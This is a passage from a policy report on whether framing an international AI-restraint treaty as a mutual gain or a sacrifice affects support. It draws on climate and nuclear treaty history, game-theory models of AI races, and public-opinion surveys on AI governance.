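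For an AI treaty, this suggests that a sober endorsement from someone known for worrying about the rival could raise public support more than an enthusiastic one from a longstanding supporter of restraint. But getting that endorsement may require concessions. Kreps and colleagues point out that extra military spending partly offset the cuts in the treaties they studied, and a government could similarly win over hawks by expanding military AI that the cap doesn't cover.

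### When opponents talk about costs

In most of the message experiments, participants heard only supporters' arguments. McCright et al. (2016) warn that studies of this kind may overestimate the effect of climate messages, because Americans also hear from people who deny that there is a problem. Opponents of a treaty can also accept that the problem exists but argue that the treaty requires too great a sacrifice.

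Hurlstone and colleagues searched major news outlets from 2012 to early 2014 for articles on how Australia's carbon tax would affect future incomes or the economy. Of the 11 they found, ten described the effect as a loss. The other reported both sides of an exchange just before the 2013 election. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, warned that the tax would cost the economy a total of $1 trillion by 2050, and the climate minister, Mark Butler, replied that the economy would be $41 trillion bigger in 2050 with a carbon price. The sample is small, but it suggests that voters may seldom hear the more favorable description unless supporters keep repeating it.

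The experiments on treaty terms give some idea of how much a cost message can reduce support. Raising the household cost of the vaccination agreement by $4 reduced support by 7 points. The best method in the climate tournament raised support by less than that, but the scales are different, so the comparison is rough. In an actual campaign, opponents could also exaggerate the cost, and supporters could dispute it.

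Using more arguments may not help. Bain and colleagues mention research suggesting that messages about the importance of climate change and messages about the co-benefits of addressing it can weaken each other when American conservatives hear both. Bernauer and McGrath think that people who have followed a debate for years have already heard most of the arguments and tend to seek out the ones they agree with. They expect messages to work better on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it. If they are right, the way an AI treaty is presented would matter most before the public has heard much from either side.

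## Have governments joined treaties because they were presented as gains?

Voters can push a government toward a treaty, but ministers and legislators decide whether to join. In 1988 the US Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ten years later the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but no president sent it to the Senate. Presidents described action on both problems as good for Americans. But officials expected the Montreal Protocol to bring huge benefits at little cost, and the Kyoto Protocol to cost far more than it returned.

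### What the United States expected from Montreal and Kyoto

Ozone depletion and climate change look alike in that long-lived gases from many countries do the damage and no country can repair it alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compared prominent estimates, made at the time, of how the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols would affect the United States.

| Billions of dollars | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal's cuts, US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto's cuts, US acts alone |
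| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The United States could expect about $170 in benefits for every dollar it spent on Montreal, and less than four cents for every dollar it spent on Kyoto. (The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.) Neither treaty put the country in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would have gained from making the Montreal cuts alone and lost from making the Kyoto cuts even if everyone else made them too. If senators believed the Kyoto figures and counted only effects on Americans, a president could hardly persuade them that the treaty was a mutual gain.

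The benefits of Montreal were mainly to health. The Environmental Protection Agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of the chemicals. The Kyoto figures came from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for developing countries.

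All these numbers depend on disputed assumptions. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emissions permits. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, argued that the treaty's benefits to the world should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply. Sunstein's argument is about what American decision-makers believed, and persuasion might have changed some of those beliefs.

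In 1987, Reagan's budget office opposed strong controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted them. A study by the president's economic advisers then found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of the controls, which helped settle the dispute in favor of the controls. The study gave officials new information that the deal was better than they had thought, rather than a new description of a deal they already understood.

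### Did the presidents' words make a difference?

When Ronald Reagan signed the Montreal Protocol, he called it a milestone for the health and well-being of everyone in the world. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, saying it would seriously harm the American economy and exempted 80% of the world. Taken alone, these two statements would fit the idea that describing a treaty as a gain or a loss determines whether governments join it.

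But Bill Clinton had already tried gain language on climate change. In *Remarks at the National Geographic Society*, Clinton (1997) promised that protecting the climate, if done properly, would bring "not burdens but benefits, not sacrifice but a higher standard of living". Three months earlier, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments, and the speech didn't change the senators' minds. Clinton also said in the speech that the United States would not accept binding limits unless important developing countries took part, and those countries refused. This failure shows that a president can use gain language prominently and still lose, but it doesn't prove that such language never works, because a unanimous vote would be hard for any wording to overcome.

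Presentation probably helped the Montreal Protocol in a different way. Scientists had found a "hole" in the planet's "protective shield", and people could easily imagine the harm, which was skin cancer. During the 1970s, Americans had already more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays after hearing warnings about ozone, though spray cans were also easy to give up. These messages warned of a danger instead of promising a benefit, so Montreal's success is not good evidence for presenting treaties as gains.

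European governments had access to the same science but reacted differently. They accused the Americans of scare-mongering, and Britain opposed strong controls partly to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a large producer of the chemicals. The company later saw it could make money from substitutes, and by 1990 European governments were pushing for a complete phase-out.

Montreal's terms also gave countries reasons to join and comply. Poor countries received ten extra years to comply and access to a fund, and members could restrict trade with countries that broke the rules. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credited much of Montreal's success to credible sanctions and enforcement. Kyoto had no comparable penalties.

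More than 130 countries ratified Kyoto. Barrett (2008) explained in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that most of them gave up little by doing so. The treaty did not require China and India to cut emissions. Russia had to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level, but they had already fallen far below that when its economy collapsed, which left it with spare permits to sell.

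Canada's decision to ratify is harder to explain by cost. It promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 25% above the 1990 level. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares countries that ratified the treaty with those that did not, and considers cost, elections, leaders' moral commitments and political institutions. Any of the last three could lead a government to sign an expensive treaty. If nobody enforces the treaty, though, a government can gain approval by signing and leave the expense to later governments, which may refuse to pay.

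Comparing two treaties can't show how much presentation matters, and climate change is also a harder problem than ozone depletion. Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein, in comparing them, underestimated how many more activities cause climate change and how much more countries must do to deal with it. For example, replacing the gas in a refrigerator is much easier than replacing a country's power stations.

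### From sharing burdens to finding opportunities

After Kyoto, climate negotiators spent years arguing about how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. Some wanted equal emissions per person, some wanted the countries that had polluted most to cut most, and others wanted the richest to pay. Averchenkova, Stern and Zenghelis (2014) thought these arguments divided countries to little purpose. In *Taming the beasts of 'burden-sharing'*, they applied seven proposed formulas to 13 countries and regions, and found that six of the seven would lead to broadly similar cuts from the major emitters. Any formula that meets an ambitious global target has to require large cuts from all of them.

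Averchenkova and colleagues recommended talking about opportunities instead, such as cleaner air, less traffic, secure energy and new investment. A city that burns less coal has cleaner air even if no other country cuts its emissions. If such local benefits are large enough, a country gains by cutting emissions even if it acts alone, as the United States would have gained by protecting the ozone layer. Averchenkova and colleagues were therefore partly claiming that governments had misjudged their own payoffs. They also wanted countries to cooperate on technology and finance, which would change those payoffs.

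The Paris Agreement followed in December 2015, and nearly every country joined. But the legal design had changed along with the language. Under Kyoto, rich countries accepted binding limits they had negotiated with one another, while Paris lets each government choose its own target and puts it under no legal duty to meet it. A government that sets its own target can make sure it gains from joining, however anyone describes the agreement.

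On the last day in Paris, the wording that mattered most was a verb in the final draft, which said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. "Shall" would have made this a legal duty, and President Obama would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which he had little chance of winning. American officials insisted on "should" and got it. This changed what the United States had to do, so it was not framing in this report's sense.

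Earlier events help to separate, roughly, the effects of design and language. In 1997, Clinton combined gain language with binding limits, and the United States stayed out. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, governments were still arguing over burdens when they turned to voluntary national pledges, and the United States, China and India all made them. This suggests that the change in design mattered more than the change in language, although politics and the price of clean energy also changed between 1997 and 2015.

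Presenting the Paris Agreement as an opportunity also did not prevent later disputes. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, he called the agreement an economic burden. The country rejoined under the next president and has since left again. Zenghelis, in *Equitably determined contributions not enough*, warned after Paris that a focus on burden-sharing would delay progress toward the agreement's goals. That may be right, but an opportunity for a country can still be a burden for its coal miners, and their representatives will probably keep describing it as one.

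### Restraint in exchange for benefits

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is more like an AI agreement because most of its members gave up a powerful technology. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by the start of 1967 could keep them, and every other member promised not to acquire them. The treaty offered benefits to both groups.

| | What they accepted | What they received | What they later disputed |
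| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members without nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons, and international inspections | Access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament talks, and assurance about their neighbors | Whether the five were disarming, and whether export controls unfairly withheld technology |
| The five members with nuclear weapons | A duty to help with civilian technology and negotiate disarmament in good faith | Fewer nuclear-armed rivals | Whether some members, such as Iran, were using civilian technology to get closer to a bomb |

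About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to tell how much the treaty's promised benefits influenced countries' decisions to join. Many members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little and gained some assurance that their neighbors would not build one. West Germany and Japan gave up more, but American military protection, which is not part of the treaty, made that easier to accept.

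The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament talks has caused the most lasting resentment. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and in 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A vague promise of future benefits may help persuade countries to sign a treaty, but it also gives members a grievance that lasts for decades.

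Civilian technology was a more tangible but riskier benefit. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced security threats. The technology-sharing clause in the earlier AI example could have the same weakness. Computing equipment or expertise that one state shares for medical research might help the other train a model that the cap forbids.

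### When the rival gains more

A deal can benefit both sides and still fail because one side benefits more. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that scholars who were optimistic about international cooperation had overlooked this problem. No world government protects states from one another, so a state has to worry that a partner will use its larger gain to become a more dangerous rival. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

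V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds falling behind.

Suppose an AI agreement is worth 4 to country A and 10 to country B, compared with no agreement, and k is the weight A gives to the gap between their gains. If k is 0.5, A values the agreement at 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 and signs. If k is 1, A values it at 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses. Telling A's leaders that both countries will gain won't overcome this refusal, and it may remind them how much B stands to get. Changing the terms could overcome it. If B gave A something worth 3, each country would gain 7, and A would sign whatever the value of k.

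Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states, but argued that it weakens quickly as the number of competitors grows. Suppose A has four rivals and compares its own gain with their average. B still gains 10 from the agreement and the other three gain nothing, so the average is 2.5. Even with k at 1, A values the agreement at 4 − (2.5 − 4) = 5.5, because it gains more than its rivals do on average. This argument is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of other countries and watch each other closely.

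Robert Powell gave a different reply in 1991. In his model, states don't care about relative gains for their own sake, but they fear that a rival could use an advantage to attack successfully. Suppose signing the original agreement gives B a 10% chance of later forcing A into concessions worth 10. A's expected loss is 1, so the agreement is still worth 4 − 1 = 3 to A. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 6 and A should refuse. Better defenses, stronger allies or inspections that gave early warning of an attack could therefore make A more willing to sign.

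Even states that care only about their own gains can disagree over how to divide the benefits of an agreement. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this to splitting a dollar, where one side can get more only if the other gets less. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) points out that expecting an agreement to last can make it harder to settle the terms. A state that cares about the future has more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to hold out for a better share, because it will live with the terms for years.

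Framing may have the best chance of working if it lowers k. *Motivations for choice* found that the importance people attach to relative gains depends on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. If calling the agreement a partnership lowered k from 1 to 0.5, A would sign the original deal. However, the study doesn't show that a word can lower k. Governments usually base their view of a rival on years of experience, which a new name for a treaty would have to outweigh.

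### Are leaders influenced by framing?

Political scientists have used Kahneman and Tversky's work on losses to explain how leaders behave. Robert Jervis argued in 1992 that leaders take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so a conflict is especially dangerous when both sides think they are defending what they already have. Jack Levy thought the idea was promising but warned that it is hard to test on historical cases. Historians seldom have independent evidence of the baseline from which a leader measured gains and losses, and if they infer from a risky choice that the leader was facing a loss, they assume the theory they are trying to test.

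Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the wording. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem from the first section to 154 serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The study's *Supporting Materials* give these estimates of how many chose the gamble over the certain result:

| | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths |
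| --- | --- | --- |
| 154 politicians | 41% | 80% |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% |

Gain and loss wording influenced politicians about as much as everyone else. The effect was clear in Belgium and Canada, but the Israeli sample of 29 politicians was too small to show much. A version of the question that made politicians feel more accountable had no clear effect on their willingness to gamble. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) also found that gain and loss wording changed the stated choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

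These results imply only that gain language makes leaders favor the certain option, not that it makes them sign treaties. A leader who sees an AI race as a gamble and a cap as the safe choice should find the cap more attractive when an adviser describes both in terms of gains. But the same wording should make a leader less willing to sign if they see their country's present lead as certain and the cap as a gamble on the rival's honesty. With that leader, describing what the country will lose if the race continues might work better, because people who see only losses ahead are more willing to take a chance.

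Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more attached than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. That would make an AI limit easier to keep than to introduce, so if a rule already exists, it might help to present a new limit as an extension of it.

All these politicians answered hypothetical questions on their own, but Reagan's officials argued for months over the science and the costs before the Montreal conference. Even if the treaty's presentation had appealed to Reagan, he would have heard objections to it.

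## Is restraint in AI development a mutual gain or a sacrifice?

The United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol's cuts even if it made them alone, but it expected to lose from the Kyoto Protocol's cuts even if every member complied. Nobody has comparable estimates for a limit on frontier AI. The value of such a limit to each side depends heavily on how likely a race is to end in a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. If the risk is small, a side that holds back gives up a good chance of winning, but if it is large enough, holding back is in each side's own interest as long as the other side does the same.

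### One race at two levels of risk

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race toward much more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers here are invented. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. If racing ends in catastrophe, both get −10 instead, whoever caused it.

When a lone race has a chance p of ending in catastrophe, the racer gets on average

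9(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 19p.

Racing is more dangerous when both sides do it, because each cuts corners to keep up. The table gives one state's average payoff at two levels of risk.

| | Catastrophe risk: 10% if one races, 20% if both do | Catastrophe risk: 20% if one races, 30% if both do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races and the other holds back | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0.8 | −0.4 |
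| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |

At the lower risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing has the higher payoff whether the other state holds back (7.1 against 6) or races (2 against 0.8). At the higher risk, it is a stag hunt, because racing against a state that holds back yields 5.2, less than the 6 from holding back too. The game changes at a lone-race risk p of 3/19, or about 16%, where the payoff from racing alone, 9 − 19p, equals 6.

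Compared with joint restraint, a lone racer could gain 3 or lose 16, and the threshold, 3/19, is the gain divided by the sum of the two. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, uses the same kind of calculation. Its threshold is a 10% risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

At either level of risk, each state does better under joint restraint than in a joint race, so a minister could truthfully call restraint a mutual gain. At the lower risk it is also a sacrifice, because each state gives up the extra 1.1 it could have had by racing alone.

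The two states may also disagree about the risk. If one believes the payoffs in the first column and the other believes those in the second, the first state will race whatever the other does. If the second state realizes this, it will race too, since racing gives it 0.5 and holding back alone gives it −0.4. In this case, persuading only the more worried government won't prevent a race.

### What a message can do in each game

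In the stag hunt, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 9/17, or about 53%. A speech that raised each state's estimate of that chance from 45% to 60% would therefore lead both to hold back instead of racing, even with the same payoffs.

The same speech would fail in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields 1.1 more than restraint if the other side holds back and 1.2 more if it races, so a self-interested state does better by racing, however confident it is that its rival will hold back. No accurate description of those payoffs would make restraint its best choice. A leader who would feel guilty about exploiting a cooperative rival might still hold back, like the guilty player in the Stockholm example, but that is a lot for military rivals to rely on.

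Unlike new wording, new evidence can change the payoffs each government expects. A report that convinced both governments that the risk from one side racing alone was 20% rather than 10% would do this, much as the study of skin cancer changed the argument over ozone.

Without such evidence, the terms have to change. At the lower risk, either a penalty of more than 1.1 for racing alone or a technology-sharing clause worth more than 1.1 to each state that held back would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspectors had only an even chance of catching a racer, the penalty would have to exceed 2.2.

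Verification can also work without a formal penalty, because a state that sees its rival racing can start racing too. As a rough guide, suppose racing is worth 7.1 to the cheater while it races alone and 2 once its rival joins, weighted by how long each phase lasts. Complying is then better than cheating if the rival joins for more than about a fifth of the race.

### Models in which restraint is self-interested

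Researchers have found the same switch in more careful models. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagined two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, but any acceleration imposes a cost c on both countries. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

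(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and acceleration raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the expected gain from accelerating is 16. A shared cost of 10 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 20 makes it a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues add that the United States and China would have to agree on the danger and each be able to check what the other was doing.

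Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed one state to be ahead. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every economically relevant field. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control of what it has built. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a great deal, their formulas give three possibilities:

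| How bad losing control is, compared with the value of a safe win | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1.6 times as bad | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| More than 8.9 times as bad | Both pause |

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. A pause would then make sense even to a government that thought losing control was slightly less bad than winning was good.

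The model's assumptions favor restraint in one respect, because a pause only delays superintelligence until it is completely safe, and one of the states still wins in the end. Two of the seven researchers also have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

In both of these models, each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, a permanent race is not stable, because a firm in the lead does better by slowing down for a while. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research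 are both stable.

In one example from this middle range, the leader knows that its rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down until the rival catches up would earn the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing on. Restraint would cost the leader only about 1.5% of what it would earn by racing, but a profit-maximizing firm would still race. The same pause would lead to lasting safety if the rival would also slow down after catching up, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

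Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, because a firm that keeps pace with that research gives up less growth.

In an earlier philosophical paper, *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) approached the same switch in steps. They began with the payoffs they thought supporters of racing had in mind, then lowered those they thought too high.

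| | Supporters' view | After counting the risks of a joint race | After doubting the winner's prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, and the game at this stage is on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety techniques. If these make joint restraint worth even slightly more than 3, the game becomes a stag hunt. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and they leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, which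 would strengthen the case for restraint.

### The case that racing still pays

The most common reason for racing is the size of the prize. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the first state to control a superintelligence could permanently end strategic competition, and that the loser could not retaliate. Overfishing eventually ruins the catch for everyone, including those who cheat, but a lead in AI may keep growing. In the earlier example, raising the value of a safe win from 9 to 20 moves the switch from a 16% risk to a 47% risk.

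Fear of losing instead raises the confidence each state needs in the other. Suppose being left behind were worth −5 rather than 2. At the higher level of risk, the game would still be a stag hunt, because the value of losing doesn't affect whether a state wants to race against one that holds back. But to hold back, each state would need to be 89% sure that the other would too, up from 53%.

The prize may also be less secure than supporters of racing assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival, who could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data center. A very large prize is also dangerous, because a state that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also imply that it would be extremely dangerous. Even *Why AGI is not like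 climate change* accepts that the dilemma would start to look like a stag hunt if racers believed they would probably lose control of what they built.

Many people doubt that they would. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% partly on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. The rest, about half or more, put the chance below 10%. The surveys didn't cover the risk from one state racing alone, but someone with such a low estimate would probably place the two states in the first column of the example.

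Restraint also delays the benefits of advanced AI, which might cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and safety researchers may need more capable systems to study. If delay reduced each state's payoff from joint restraint from 6 to 5, the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 4/19, or about 21%. At a 20% risk, it would therefore be a prisoner's dilemma again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

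Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't immediately see each other's progress. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms could see each other's systems only after a delay, a longer delay let a firm that cheated build a bigger lead before anyone responded. At low risk, restraint was impossible however short the delay. At intermediate risk, it was possible only if the delay was short enough, and at high risk it was possible with any delay.

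Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers the most direct challenge to the idea that danger encourages restraint. Suppose a prize V goes to whichever side deploys AGI first, deployment costs 10 and is safe 80% of the time, and a catastrophe costs each side 100. On average, the two sides get

leader: 0.8V − 20 − 10

follower: −20.

The expected loss of 20 from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only if V is above 37.5. Between those values, both sides rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the first threshold would stay at 12.5 and the second would rise to 262.5, so more danger would widen the range in which both sides act against their own interests.

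The danger cancels out because Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the other side doesn't. Neither line covers the case where both wait. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose before the race begins, so joint restraint is still possible. In both models, a state should race if it is sure its rival will. The models differ on whether rivals can still influence each other, and algebra can't settle that question.

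Tan proposes changing the payoffs. With these numbers, the range of harmful races disappears if the winner has to give the loser 40% of the prize. Making developers liable for the harm they cause could work too, though nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Warnings about catastrophe can backfire in Tan's model when each side thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state believes its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. It then thinks that deploying first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so even a tiny prize is worth racing for. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to deploy first. A minister who stresses the danger should therefore also explain why the other side can be trusted to avoid it.

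Companies can be in a similar position. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms race once the potential market is large enough, even though each would expect to lose by achieving AGI.

### Does a rival's restraint make racing more tempting?

In the common-pool game, taking more became more profitable when others held back. Whether AI works this way also depends on the risk. The table shows how much more a state in the earlier example gets by racing than by holding back.

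| Catastrophe risk if one races / if both race | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 15% | +2.05 | +1.35 |
| 10% / 20% | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| 20% / 30% | −0.8 | +0.9 |

When the risk is lowest, a rival's restraint makes racing more tempting, because a state that races alone is more likely to win and faces less danger than in a joint race. When the risk is highest, the rival's restraint removes the temptation, because racing would endanger an otherwise safe world. Telling a government that its rivals have agreed to hold back could therefore encourage it to show restraint if it fears catastrophe, but to race if it doesn't.

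In Abraham and colleagues' model, a rival's restraint always makes acceleration less attractive. A country that accelerates alone causes a loss that both countries bear, whereas it would face that loss anyway if its rival were already accelerating.

The temptation to race may be strongest for a state that is behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader prefers to pause whatever the other state does. If the leader pauses and the other state races, the other state's chance of winning rises from 12% to about 38%. For a state that otherwise expects to lose, that gain is worth the risk of losing control. Telling it that the leader will pause only confirms that it can gain by racing. Guaranteeing it a share of the benefits might change its mind, since it would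 then have less to gain by overtaking the leader.

### Can calling it a dilemma make it one?

Saying that an AI race is inevitable may help cause one. *Theory Roulette*, by Ortmann and Veit, makes a similar argument about climate change, which economists often describe as a tragedy of the commons, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Building on work by the philosopher Matthew Kopec, the paper warns that governments that accept this description may expect others to free-ride and then do so themselves, which seems to confirm the description.

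Kopec suggested reminding people that the assumptions behind the model are not strictly true. Ortmann and Veit think this is too weak, because every model simplifies. A subway map is false in many ways and still gets people to the right station. They argue that the evidence often fits several models equally well. Countries that have failed to cut emissions may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt where they have underestimated the danger. When the evidence doesn't favor one model, they suggest also considering what could happen if people believe each one.

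In the AI example, this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy is possible only in the stag hunt. At the higher level of risk, experts who insisted that the other side was bound to race could push each government's confidence that the other will hold back below 53%. Both would then race, and each would get 0.5 instead of 6. At the lower level of risk, self-interested governments would race regardless of how experts described the game.

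Actions can encourage racing, just as describing AI development as a race can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a full race to AGI, but that if one began racing, it could convince the other that it had to race as well. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies and countries may be racing even though going fast is not clearly good for them.

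Governments may still have reason not to choose the more hopeful description, because a state that wrongly believes it is in a stag hunt may hold back while its rival races. At the lower level of risk, that state would get 0.8 instead of the 2 it would get by racing too, a loss of 1.2. Two states that wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma at the higher level of risk lose 5.5 each, so with these numbers too much pessimism leads to the larger loss. A government that thinks being left behind would end its independence would put the loss from misplaced trust much higher, and would want inspections before it relied on the more hopeful description.

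## How do publics respond to different ways of presenting AI safety rules?

A government that wants to limit AI needs voters to accept the limit, whether it sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In most countries surveyed, people already prefer safety to faster innovation, so a minister promoting an AI agreement would start with some public support. Researchers have tested a few messages about AI on randomly chosen groups, and most had little effect on support for rules or cooperation. None of these tests seems to have compared gain wording with sacrifice wording for an AI treaty.

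### What people prefer before they hear a message

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or technology firms in charge, and were national or international. Participants chose a rule about 56% of the time when it put safety first and 44% when it put innovation first. Their average preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety.

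| Country | Safety or innovation? | International or national rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| Brazil, South Africa | Safety, less strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| China | No significant preference | National |

Citizens of the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would need most, were the least enthusiastic about international rules. The Chinese result on safety was in the same direction as the others but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072), so Chinese respondents may have had a weak preference for safety.

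People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Whether they were on the political left or right made no difference. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly. Most people who negotiate and ratify treaties belong to this group, so they could be harder to persuade than the public.

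*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, tested proposals closer to treaties than any of these. In 2024, the researchers asked 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China to choose between imaginary global agreements on AI. As in the climate experiments, people preferred agreements with many members. They also preferred those written under United Nations leadership and supported some forms of enforcement. Agreements to protect personal data were more popular than agreements on weapons or jobs, even though more people named weapons and jobs as their main worry. The researchers suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy.

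This study comes closest to testing public support for an AI treaty, but it varied the agreement's terms, not their description. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did the same.

A treaty between rivals also has to overcome distrust. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* used parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that respondents in both trusted their own government most on AI and the rival country least. The Cold War experiment on nuclear cuts suggests that this distrust could lower support for a proposal from the rival country.

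### Messages about the race with China

The earliest test of messages about AI rivalry is now mainly of historical interest. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment in which all the participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

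- A national security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

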